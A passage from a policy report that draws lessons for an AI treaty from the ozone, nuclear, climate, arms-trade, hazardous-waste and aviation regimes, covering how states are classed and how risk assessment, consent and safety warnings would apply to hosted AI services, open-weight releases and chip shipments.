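Training limits could continue to apply to a handful of states, but duties on deployment would have to cover a growing number, because more people in more states will become able to cause a given harm.

### What country counts miss

A count by country depends on whether companies are assigned to the country where they are based or the one where they operate. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records both for 137 elements of the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activities on its territory. Being home to a company or hosting its activities does not by itself give a government control.

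American companies run 87 of the Oxford data center hubs, but only 26 hubs of any ownership are in the United States, so at least 61 American-run hubs must be abroad. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore ask in *AI Compute Sovereignty* who owns the data centers as well as where they are. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the American share by location, but it measures ownership. Washington might be able to regulate a data center in Malaysia through its American owner when it could not do so through Malaysian law.

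Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also explains that US export rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing outside China. If a Chinese company trained a frontier model on rented chips in Malaysia, the model would be counted as Chinese in data sorted by the developer's affiliation. But Malaysia would be bound by the limits under a treaty that defines an AI-developing state by where the training happens.

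Smuggling makes even the location of chips uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. A secret site with one twenty-fifth of that amount, the equivalent of 26,400 H100s, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months.

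## How the ozone, nuclear and climate treaties divided states

Negotiators of earlier treaties also had to decide which states would carry the heavier duties and write a test to tell the states apart. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, divides states by a combination of development status and consumption of the harmful chemicals. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides them by whether they had exploded a nuclear device by a certain date, and the 1992 climate convention lists countries by name. All three tests are still in force, so there is a long record of how states responded to them.

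### The ozone treaty's grace period

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that thin the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* lets a developing country comply with the main controls ten years late if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals on the treaty's first list. The country must fall below that threshold when the treaty takes effect for it, or at any later time up to January 1, 1999.

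Consumption here does not mean use. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines it by a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose country P, with 10 million people, makes 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and sells 6,000 of them to country Q, which has 30 million people and makes none. P's consumption is 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000 tonnes, or 0.4 kilograms per person. Q's is 6,000 tonnes, or 0.2 kilograms per person. Q qualifies for the grace period if it is a developing country, but P consumes too much per person to qualify, whatever its income. The two countries' consumption adds up to the 10,000 tonnes that P made, so each tonne counts once. The treaty also weights chemicals by the damage they do, so a tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

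A developing country of a billion people could consume almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still stay under the per-person limit. Counting per person is fair for refrigerators, which serve people, but it would make no sense for limits on AI training, because a country's population doesn't make a model trained there any less dangerous.

For CFCs, the delay turned out to be fourteen years. The richer states moved their own deadline from 2000 to 1996, but the ten-year grace period still ran from 2000, so Article 5 states had until 2010. In the meantime, they had to keep their annual CFC consumption under 0.3 kilograms per person.

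Article 5 states' duties also depend on outside help. If one of these states cannot comply because promised money or technology has not arrived, it can notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings until they have met to discuss it. The money comes from a fund run by seven states from each group. Donors had paid in $5 billion by late 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). For 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel put the fund's needs at $1.23 to $1.69 billion. The parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A gap of that size could give poorer states a legal excuse for missing their targets.

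### Limits that follow the factory

The Montreal Protocol limited every party's consumption of ozone-depleting substances, and parties with factories that made them had a separate limit on production. Each party's deadlines depended on its development status.

Suppose P made 10,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, the base year. From 1994 it could make a quarter of that, 2,500 tonnes, plus another 1,000 tonnes to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 states. From 1996 it could make CFCs only for those states and for a few uses that the parties agreed were essential. The allowance for Article 5 states shrank in steps from 2003 and ended in 2010. Without that allowance, the grace period would have done little for a country like Q, which had no CFC factories.

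States that deploy AI would not need an allowance like this under a training limit, because they could keep running existing models. But this also makes a training limit weaker than a limit on CFC production. The stock of CFCs eventually runs out after the factories close, whereas a published model can be copied indefinitely.

The treaty's clearest role-based duty dates from the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the controls to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Some factories that make refrigerants emit one of them, HFC-23, as a by-product. Since 2020, any party to the amendment with such a factory has had to destroy as much of this HFC-23 as practicable. The grace periods cover the cuts in other HFCs but not this requirement, so the duty is the same for a factory in China as for one in Germany.

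It has been hard to tell whether the factories comply. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) describes a technical panel's finding that reported HFC-23 emissions differed considerably from concentrations measured in the air. According to IISD, such gaps were still among the more contentious subjects at the parties' 2025 meeting.

Every party must also license its imports and exports of the chemicals, including used and recycled ones. This is a weaker duty than getting the importer's consent to shipments, which some treaties on hazardous exports require, but it covers countries that only trade in the chemicals.

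The ozone treaty bans its members from trading controlled substances with non-members, unless the members find that a non-member meets the treaty's controls and has supplied data to prove it. An AI treaty could set the same conditions for selling chips to non-members.

### Who counts as a developing country

The protocol never defines "developing country". At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties adopted a list of countries, recorded in Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989). UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification* shows later requests to join the list from Georgia, Moldova, Armenia and others, and requests to leave it from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia. The five states that asked to leave were preparing to join the European Union or had just joined it, so they had their own reasons to give up the status.

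The parties have sometimes attached conditions to Article 5 status. South Africa received it after promising not to resume using chemicals it had already phased out, and not to ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had made before 1997. Under another decision, a state with provisional Article 5 status loses it if it does not report its base-year data in time, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

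Nobody has managed to reclassify a state against its will. When the U.S. Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it declared that China was not a developing country, and one senator complained that China's advantages rested on decisions more than 30 years old. In 2023, the United States asked the other parties to reclassify China. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, this was the first time one party had nominated another for reclassification. Russia and Brazil replied that only the state concerned could request this, and China called the proposal an attempt to politicize the treaty. Internal e-mails among EU governments, published as *Montreal Protocol* (2023), show why few wanted to support the proposal. German officials thought it had little chance of success and could endanger the whole Kigali Amendment. French officials pointed out that China's income per person, $12,850,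 was below the $13,845 at which donors stop counting a country as developing. Poland wanted to reclassify some countries, but only to end their funding, because it doubted they would ever accept earlier deadlines.

In practice, governments have got around the problem by separating the privileges of Article 5 status, which are later deadlines, access to the fund and exemption from paying into it. The French officials described an informal understanding under which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates keep the status but do not request money.

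The Kigali Amendment also split the Article 5 states into two groups. Down To Earth reported from the negotiations that one group, led by China, accepted a baseline of its average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, while the rest insisted on 2024 to 2026. India and several rich Gulf states took the later schedule. Both baseline periods were still in the future when the parties agreed to them, so a country could raise its allowance by consuming more in those years. If an AI treaty based limits on each state's computing in a future year, it would give states a similar reason to build computing capacity quickly.

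Even so, the Kigali Amendment had 176 of a possible 198 ratifications by November 2026, according to allAfrica. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### The nuclear treaty's closed class

The NPT has two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main duties are in five articles of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

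- Article I: nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all their nuclear material. No party may supply such a state with nuclear material or specialized equipment for peaceful use unless the material involved is under inspection.
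- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it should do so.
- Article VI: all parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states by role, regardless of wealth. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so states that tested later can never qualify. India exploded a device in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, which it has never agreed to do. An advantage of the cutoff was that no government could rush to test a bomb and qualify, since the date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature.

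The NPT has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, since many states that could have built a bomb were allies under American protection. But inspections and supplier rules made a secret program slower and riskier.

Article VI has caused lasting resentment. States without nuclear weapons accepted a permanent ban and inspections in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament that has no deadline. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be keeping that promise. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. At the review conference that spring,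 the conference president cut much of the disarmament language in search of consensus. The cuts included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply keeping the weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The conference still failed, as the two before it had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this failure mainly to a dispute over Iran, so resentment over Article VI cannot fully explain it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless warned the five that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Almost all have so far, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

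### From country lists to self-set pledges

Under the climate convention of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only listed states had to limit their emissions. The lists were clear, and for a few years they covered most of the main emitters. Emissions then grew fastest in unlisted countries, and China, which had no limit under Kyoto, became the largest emitter in the 2000s.

The lists kept the United States out of Kyoto. In July 1997, months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would bind the listed countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Canada later withdrew, complaining that the two largest emitters had no obligations under it.

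The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists for emission cuts. Each party now sets its own target and reports on it, although developed countries still owe financial help. By November 18, 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to a draft from that month's climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The draft puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if states carry out all their current plans, against more than 4°C in some projections made before Paris. Many more states have made pledges than accepted limits under Kyoto, but the pledges are too small to meet the agreed goal of well below 2°C. Letting states choose their own targets also failed to keep the United States in the agreement, which it left for the second time in January 2026.

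Letting states set their own limits would work worse for AI than it does for climate. Where training limits are a weakest-link problem, everyone would be only as well protected as the loosest pledge allowed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ozone treaty is the encouraging precedent, and it closely resembles the AI case in having few producers to control. By one count, only 15 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals when the treaty began. But those companies could sell substitutes. According to the Stimson Center, industry opposition weakened once companies saw that controls were inevitable and began looking for alternatives. An AI developer that gives up a stronger model can offer only a weaker one, which is enough for many customers but not for an army or a company competing with its rivals.

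Ozone-depleting chemicals were also easier to count than AI capabilities. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage in any year, while the models that can be trained below a fixed FLOP threshold get stronger each year as training methods improve.

Violations of the ban on CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an undeclared rise in CFC-11 emissions, and a British campaign group traced it to illegal production in China. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable evidence for the whole world to see.

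The nuclear comparison has a different weakness, which is that a frontier model has no separate civilian version. Inspectors can track uranium and check whether a civilian plant is diverting it, which is why some proposals would treat AI chips similarly. But the same model that a hospital uses to read scans might also help someone attack another hospital, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article IV promise of help with peaceful uses would be much harder to keep safely for AI.

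Three treaties are too few to isolate the effect of how each one divided its members. The ozone treaty also had a fund and trade bans, and the chemicals it limited had substitutes and few producers. Any of these may have mattered more than its classes of states. Equal duties do not guarantee compliance either. The Biological Weapons Convention binds all its parties alike but has no inspections, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors revealed the program. The three treaties do show that states have accepted production limits that applied to any state with a factory, and that 186 states have stayed in a treaty that gives five others a permanent privilege.

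### Open and closed classes

The treaties differ in whether a state can change class and in who decides.

| Rule | What puts a state in the class | Who decides | Can a state enter or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone grace period | Developing country with low consumption | The parties, at the state's own request | Yes, if it asks |
| Ozone production limits | Making a controlled chemical | Nobody; the limit applies automatically | Yes, by starting or stopping |
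| Nuclear-weapon state | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | The treaty text | No new members |
| Climate lists of 1992 | Being named on a list | The parties, with the state's consent | Rarely |
| Paris targets | No classes | Each state sets its own target | Does not apply |

The United States and China might prefer a closed class for AI, in which existing AI-developing states may continue under supervision and all other states promise not to start. Such a treaty would be simple to write, and a cutoff date in the past would prevent a rush to qualify. But it would be a harsher version of the NPT's bargain, because frontier models bring in money as well as military power, and states such as France or India would be giving up an industry. With an open class, the same training limit would apply to any state whose developers reached it, so latecomers would at least face the same rule as the leaders.

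Production limits are the better model for deciding which states count as AI-developing. Few states would volunteer for that group. A training threshold would apply automatically, although someone would still have to measure each training run.

Dividing states into classes can also affect their votes. Wasil and colleagues report that the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, a criterion that other states can come to meet. An AI agency could give the most capable states a similar voice without permanently fixing which states qualify.

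The threshold will need frequent revision, and the NPT is a poor model for this because each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment. The treaty has never been amended. Under the ozone treaty, adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment that each state must ratify, and 22 parties have still not ratified the Kigali Amendment after ten years. Tightening the limits on chemicals already covered takes only a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the Article 5 states and the other parties. The decision normally binds every party within months, without ratification.

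States would have to change a training threshold by the quicker route. But the ozone parties have always relied on consensus. In July 2026, when two countries wanted the same committee seat, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's 40 years. If a change required separate majorities of AI-developing and AI-deploying states, either AI-developing state could block a lower threshold as long as there are only two, because a majority of two is both.

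## Exporter and importer duties in the arms, waste and aviation treaties

The ozone, nuclear and climate treaties mostly classify states by what they make or by whether they are named on a list. Treaties on dangerous trade instead attach duties to each transfer, so a state can be an exporter in one deal and an importer in another. This suits AI, since a state can both supply and import models.

Advanced AI carries the kinds of risk posed by weapons, hazardous waste and aircraft. The rules for these three differ largely because different people are at risk. A government that buys weapons usually wants them, and the victims may be its own citizens or its neighbors, so the Arms Trade Treaty leaves the main decision to the exporter. Hazardous waste mostly harms people who live near where it ends up, so the Basel Convention gives the importing state a veto. A fault in an aircraft's design can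 be discovered years after the sale, so the country that oversees the designer has to keep sending out safety information.

### Assessing the risk of an arms sale

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. According to Abramson, in *Special Report*, it was the first agreement to require common global standards for trade in a wide range of conventional weapons. It covers weapons from warships to small arms and counts export, import, transit and brokering as forms of transfer.

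An exporting government has to apply two tests, which are in Articles 6 and 7 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013):

- Article 6 is a ban. A government may not authorize a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. Nor may it do so if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.
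- Article 7 is a risk assessment. The exporter considers whether the weapons could undermine peace and security, or help someone commit terrorism, organized crime or serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. It then looks for ways to reduce the risk, such as a joint program with the importer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse.

The treaty does not define "overriding", so a government that wants to sell has some room to decide that the benefits outweigh the danger. The rules are also much stricter before a sale is authorized than afterward, when an exporter that learns something alarming can choose whether to reassess the sale.

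The United States is not a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, but one of its decisions illustrates the problem with acting late. In May 2024 it paused a shipment of about 3,500 heavy bombs to Israel because of the harm they might do in the crowded city of Rafah. At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), Laura Boillot of the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that the pause came after extensive harm had occurred. The restriction covered only the 2,000-pound bombs, and the US government later reversed it.

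The other states in the chain have lighter duties. Under Article 8, an importer must supply information, such as documents that identify the end user, when the exporter asks. It must also be able to regulate its imports "where necessary". It can ask about pending export licences, but the exporter does not need the importer's consent. Article 9 requires transit states to regulate shipments through their territory where necessary and feasible. Article 10 requires every party to regulate brokers, which may include registering them.

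Article 11 concerns diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the authorized user. All the states involved in a transfer must try to prevent it, and a state that detects a case must act, for instance by warning other countries that might be affected. Article 13 requires every party to report its exports and imports each year, but it may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

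### Who joined and who reports

In August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties and another 25 signatories that had not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United States is one of the 25 and gave notice in 2019 that it did not intend to join. Israel has also signed without ratifying, and Russia has never signed. Together these three countries supplied 53 percent of the world's major arms exports in 2021 to 2025, based on the shares in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). The treaty's parties therefore supplied less than half, even though they include seven of the ten largest exporters, among them China, France and Germany.

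The five largest arms importers, Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan, are also not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia, which all host large AI data centers, have signed the treaty but are not parties either. A treaty can include most of the world's states and still leave out most of the trade. If the United States alone stayed out of an AI treaty, most of the computing power for AI would fall outside it.

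Many parties also fail to report. By August 27, 2026, 70 of the 115 parties that owed a report on their 2025 trade had filed one, or 61 percent, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026). The rate at the same stage was 72 percent for 2015, the first year, but it fell quickly and has stayed between 54 and 64 percent for the past eight reporting rounds. Late reports eventually raised the 2015 rate to 87 percent, but the 2024 rate has reached only 69 percent so far. Governments also withheld 30 percent of their 2025 reports from the public, up from 8 percent in the first year.

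Some of the reports are missing because states lack staff, and a voluntary fund has paid for 119 projects to help states carry out the treaty. An AI treaty that required annual reports from every deploying state would probably have similar gaps. A better design would require frequent reports only from the few states that train frontier models or host large data centers.

Reports of authorized sales reveal little about diversion. Parties compare diversion cases in a special forum, but the Secretariat invites only parties and signatories, so the public learns little about how much diversion the treaty prevents. Outside investigators have documented some failures. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons found in war zones, reported that an antitank missile an EU manufacturer had sold to the US Army reached Islamic State fighters in Iraq within two months of leaving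 the factory.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a political agreement among 42 states that supply weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Members coordinate their export control lists and exchange information about sales, but the arrangement gives importing states no duties. The United States and Russia belong to it and China does not, almost the reverse of the Arms Trade Treaty's membership. Members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the lists.

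A suppliers' club of this kind could work for AI chips, because very few countries can make them. But it would give importing states no say and no reason to investigate diversion.

### Notice and consent for hazardous waste

Prior informed consent means that an exporter must tell the importing state about a shipment and get its agreement before sending it. The procedure is in Article 6 of the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. Suppose that a factory in country X wants to send used solvents to a treatment plant in country Y, by way of a port in country Z:

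1. X notifies the authorities in Y and Z in writing, or makes the factory do so. The notice must be in a language that Y accepts.
2. Y replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information.
3. Z also has to consent, and has 60 days to reply. Its silence counts as consent only if it has already waived the requirement.
4. X lets the shipment leave after receiving confirmation that Y has agreed and that a contract obliges the plant to treat the waste safely.
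5. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it. The plant confirms that the waste has arrived and, later, that it has disposed of it. If X hears nothing, it must alert Y.

A factory that regularly sends the same kind of waste by the same route can use one notice for up to twelve months.

Under the waste treaty, the importing state's consent does not end the exporting state's responsibility. The exporting state must still stop the export if it has reason to believe that the receiving plant will mishandle the waste, and it cannot transfer its duty to require safe treatment to the importing state. The importing state can also define more substances as hazardous under its own law. Once it has told the other parties, their exporters need its consent for those substances as well.

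Articles 8 and 9 cover failed and illegal shipments. If the plant in Y cannot complete the contract, X must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back, normally within 90 days, unless there is another safe way to dispose of it. Shipments made without notice or consent, or with consent that the exporter got by fraud, are illegal traffic. X has 30 days to get the waste back if the exporter is to blame, or to arrange safe disposal elsewhere if a return is impracticable, while Y must arrange the disposal if the importer is to blame.

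These deadlines are hard to enforce. In 2013 and 2014, containers labelled as recyclable plastic arrived in the Philippines from Canada, but many held household garbage. Canada took back 69 of them in 2019, after the Philippines recalled its ambassador. Many traders avoid the procedure altogether. The European Commission has estimated that 15 to 30 percent of the EU's waste shipments may be illegal.

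The Basel Convention gives states a stronger reason to join than the Arms Trade Treaty does, because its parties may not trade hazardous waste with non-parties except under separate agreements with equally sound environmental rules. The convention has roughly 190 parties, though the United States is not one of them. The trade restriction may not be the main reason so many states have joined, because states that fear becoming a dumping ground want the convention's protection anyway.

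### The Ban Amendment

Basel's original rules did not distinguish between rich and poor states. Many governments came to doubt that consent was enough, since a poor state might agree because it needed the money or because someone had bribed an official. The parties adopted the Ban Amendment in 1995, according to WikiWaste's *UN Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary movements of Hazardous Wastes*. It entered into force on December 5, 2019.

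The Basel Convention's Ban Amendment forbids listed states to send hazardous waste to unlisted ones, for either disposal or recycling. The list consists of the members of the EU and of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, plus Liechtenstein. Trade between two unlisted states still needs only notice and consent. The amendment therefore added a rough division by wealth to a treaty that sorts states by role. Mexico is on the list because it belongs to the OECD, while Singapore, a richer country, is not.

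A listed state that has accepted the amendment may not send hazardous waste to a state outside the list, even if the receiving state consents and has an excellent recycling plant. This is defensible for a product that most countries do not want. A similar ban on supplying poorer states with advanced AI models would be perverse, because they mainly complain that they have too little access, and the ban would widen the gap they want to close.

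Part of the reasoning behind the ban does apply to AI. Rich countries were tempted to export waste that their own laws made expensive to handle at home. An AI company might likewise offer foreigners a model that had failed its home country's safety tests. A treaty could forbid this without dividing states by wealth if it required each supplier state to apply at least its domestic safety rules to exports.

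### Aviation's duty after the sale

An airliner may be designed in one country and registered in another. Aviation law calls the first country the state of design and the second the state of registry. Their duties are in *Annex 8 — Airworthiness of Aircraft* (2022), a set of standards from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

Suppose Kenya registers an airliner of a French-designed type for the first time. Kenya must inform France, and from then on France must send Kenya any general information it finds necessary for flying the type safely. This includes orders to inspect the aircraft, replace a part or change an operating limit. Kenya then either adopts the order directly or assesses it and takes appropriate action. Kenya must also have a system for reporting faults in larger aircraft to the designer, and France must have one for deciding whether the faults require action and for telling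 other states what to do.

The duty continues as long as the aircraft is in service, even if the first buyer sells it. Since November 26, 2026, it has covered modifications more explicitly. If a firm in a third country designs a modification to the airliner, that country must send safety information about it to every state with a modified aircraft on its register. Sensitive security information goes securely to the responsible authorities and is left out of the general bulletins.

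Some states have too few inspectors to carry out their duties. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) suggests that they make an agreement with another state, hire outside experts or share a regional inspection body. A state that does so remains responsible for the result and should not loosen its rules.

A working paper for the ICAO Assembly warned that political and economic measures may affect the technical help that aircraft manufacturers give. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, suspended parts and support for Russian airlines in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, although the passengers who depend on that support have no influence over the dispute.

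### Applying the rules to a hosted service

The table shows how these duties would work for the three main ways of supplying AI.

| Duty | Hosted service | Open-weight release | Chip shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk first | Works, and can be repeated | Works, but only before release | Works for each buyer |
| Get the importing state's consent | Works, with much paperwork | Fails | Works |
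| Take the product back | Easy, but harms users | Fails | Possible, but the holder may resist |
| Send safety information later | Works well | Works in part | Works |

In the earlier example, a company in state A runs its model in state B and sells access to a user in state C. The treaty would first have to define what counts as a transfer. The weights move only from A to B, so if the treaty covered only weights, C would not count as an importer. For C to count, the definition would have to include offering the service to people there.

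Before the launch, A's government would assess what users could do with the model and how much the safeguards reduce the danger. It could not examine millions of customers one by one, as it might examine a foreign army, so it would have to judge the company's system for checking them. Later reassessment should be compulsory, unlike in the Arms Trade Treaty, because an AI company can tighten its safeguards at any time, while an arms exporter cannot control a bomb after it has arrived.

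C could then give or refuse consent as it would under Basel. One notice a year might cover a service unless the company substantially changed the model. The paperwork would still be heavy. American and Chinese organizations released 80 notable models in 2025, and notifying 190 states about each would take 15,200 notices, or one per state every four or five days. Limiting the duty to frontier models would reduce the number considerably.

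The treaty would also need a rule for importing states that do not reply to a request for consent. Under the Basel Convention, a state that never replies receives no waste, which is a safe outcome. If the same rule applied to AI, a state that never replied would cut its own hospitals off from a useful service. If silence counted as consent after 60 days, the service could continue, but many governments would be treated as having consented to models that nobody there had looked at.

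When C refuses, the company can block customers by billing address and network location. Some people will disguise where they are. Anthropic had difficulty separating foreign from domestic users in June 2026, which suggests that even users who don't hide their location can be hard to sort quickly.

Taking the product back is the easiest step, since the company can switch off access. But C is likely to want the service to continue, unlike a state that has received unwanted waste. The businesses that lost Anthropic's models without warning needed protection against withdrawal, so a treaty should require advance notice except in an emergency.

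Aviation's duty to share safety information works better for AI than for aircraft, because the company can repair the model once for all users, while every airline has to repair its own planes. A would still have to tell C about serious faults, because a hospital in C may already have acted on wrong answers. C would report misuse and failures to A.

C's consent protects only C. Someone there could use the model to attack a hospital in state D, which never consented to the transfer. A's risk assessment therefore has to include harm to third countries, as the arms treaty's assessment does, even when C's government is eager to buy.

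### Applying the rules to an open-weight release

If the company in A publishes the model's weights, someone in C could download them from a website in another country and run them on rented chips in B.

When a developer in state A publishes a model, the risk assessment matters more because it is the last point at which A has control. It is also harder, because an arms exporter can assess a particular buyer, whereas anyone can obtain a published model. The assessor has to assume that capable criminals will get the model and stop it from refusing harmful requests. The ban in Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty would almost never apply, since A's government would rarely know of a specific crime in advance. An AI treaty would need a ban based on what the model can do, such as giving substantial help with a pathogen, regardless of who uses it.

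Requiring states' consent would not work for published models. If any one of 190 states could veto a release, hardly anyone could publish a model. A refusal that covered only a state's own territory would have little effect, because its residents could get a copy from another website. C could forbid large data centers on its territory to run the model, but it would do so under its own domestic law, with no help from A.

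A company could still tell governments 60 days before it releases an open model and let them test it, so that hospitals and power companies have time to repair the software flaws it can find. Developers would object to the delay, and a rival might publish first. Open models lag behind closed ones by about half a year, so governments already get that much warning of a hacking ability that a closed model has. The 60 days would matter most when an open model was the first to have a dangerous ability.

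The model cannot be taken back, so a deadline like the Basel Convention's 30 days for returning waste would be meaningless. Basel also allows safe disposal elsewhere when return is impracticable. By analogy, the developer could pay for tools that detect the model's misuse and for repairs to software attacked with it. The law of state responsibility governs whether the developer's home state must also compensate victims.

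A duty to send warnings after release would work only partly for downloaded AI models. France knows to send information about an airliner to Kenya because Kenya has registered it, but no one registers downloads of a model. The largest models need a data center, so host states could require operators of large sites to sign up for warnings and act on them. Everyone else would have to rely on public bulletins, which attackers can also read. A separate channel for security information, like the one in aviation, would help with the most sensitive faults, but it would leave out a small clinic running a model on its own computer.

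Aviation's rule on modifications fits open models well. Companies often retrain a published model and distribute the new version. The state where such a company is based could be responsible for passing on warnings about that version, while the original developer's state remained responsible for the original. This would work for established firms but not for anonymous users who post a version with its refusals removed.

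### Applying the rules to a chip shipment

A chip shipment resembles the older trades most closely, because chips are physical goods that customs officers can count. Suppose a supplier in state A sells 10,000 AI chips to a data center company in state B. A would assess the buyer and the intended use. B would provide documents about the end user and consent before the chips left. Brokers would have to register, which matters because a reseller may be the only buyer that A sees.

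Basel's signed document and confirmation of arrival would help against chip smuggling. If the recipient had to sign a receipt for each shipment at its approved destination, a missing receipt would alert the supplier's government much sooner than a mismatch in trade statistics, such as the one between Malaysia and China. But a front company could sign for the chips and move them the next day, so B would have to keep inspecting the site.

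Chips can physically be returned, but a country usually wants to keep them because they are expensive, whereas it usually wants to get rid of foreign garbage. If importing state B refused to return the chips, exporting state A could stop repairs, software updates and further deliveries. That threat is weaker if B can buy chips elsewhere. The terms that governments have attached to chip exports vary from deal to deal.

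Unapproved users can also get access to chips that never move. The company in B might rent its chips over the internet to a developer whom A would never have approved as a buyer. The arms treaty's records track where a weapon goes, so similar records for chips would not show this kind of diversion. An AI treaty would also need to require host states to make data centers keep checking their customers after the checks at the time of sale.

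### What informed consent would require

A government can judge a shipment of solvents from its chemical composition, its quantity and the plant that will treat it. A model's name and the amount of computation used in training are much less informative. To give informed consent to an AI service, C would need at least:

- test results for dangerous capabilities, both with the safeguards on and with them off;
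- evidence of how well the model works in C's languages and for its likely uses there, including choices such as how a tuberculosis model balances missed cases against false alarms;
- the location of the data center, the people who can read users' requests, and the authorities that can order the service to stop;
- a list of changes that would require a new notice, and a contact for reporting incidents.

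Suppliers would object that some of the information an importer might want is secret. The Arms Trade Treaty largely allows for this, since exporting states share information about a licence subject to their own laws and policies. The Basel Convention favors the importer, because the shipment has to wait while the importing state asks questions. An AI treaty should follow Basel here, with a confidential channel for details that would help attackers.

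C would also need the right to decide what counts as dangerous. A might worry about pathogens and hacking, while C might worry more about false medical advice in a language the developer had barely tested. The Basel Convention lets importing states add to the list of hazardous wastes, and an AI treaty could let C require notice for particular uses.

Few governments could check a supplier's claims on their own. As in aviation, several states could share a testing office, or one state could rely on another's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision. An office shared by ten African states, for example, could examine each frontier model once instead of ten times. It would need access to the model before release, including a version without safeguards, and suppliers would be reluctant to give that access unless the treaty required it.

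Finally, C has to be able to refuse. If its hospitals depend on one company's model and the company replaces that model, the government will feel pressure to approve the new version whatever the notice contains. A treaty could ease the pressure by requiring the company to keep the old version running while C decides.

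## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers

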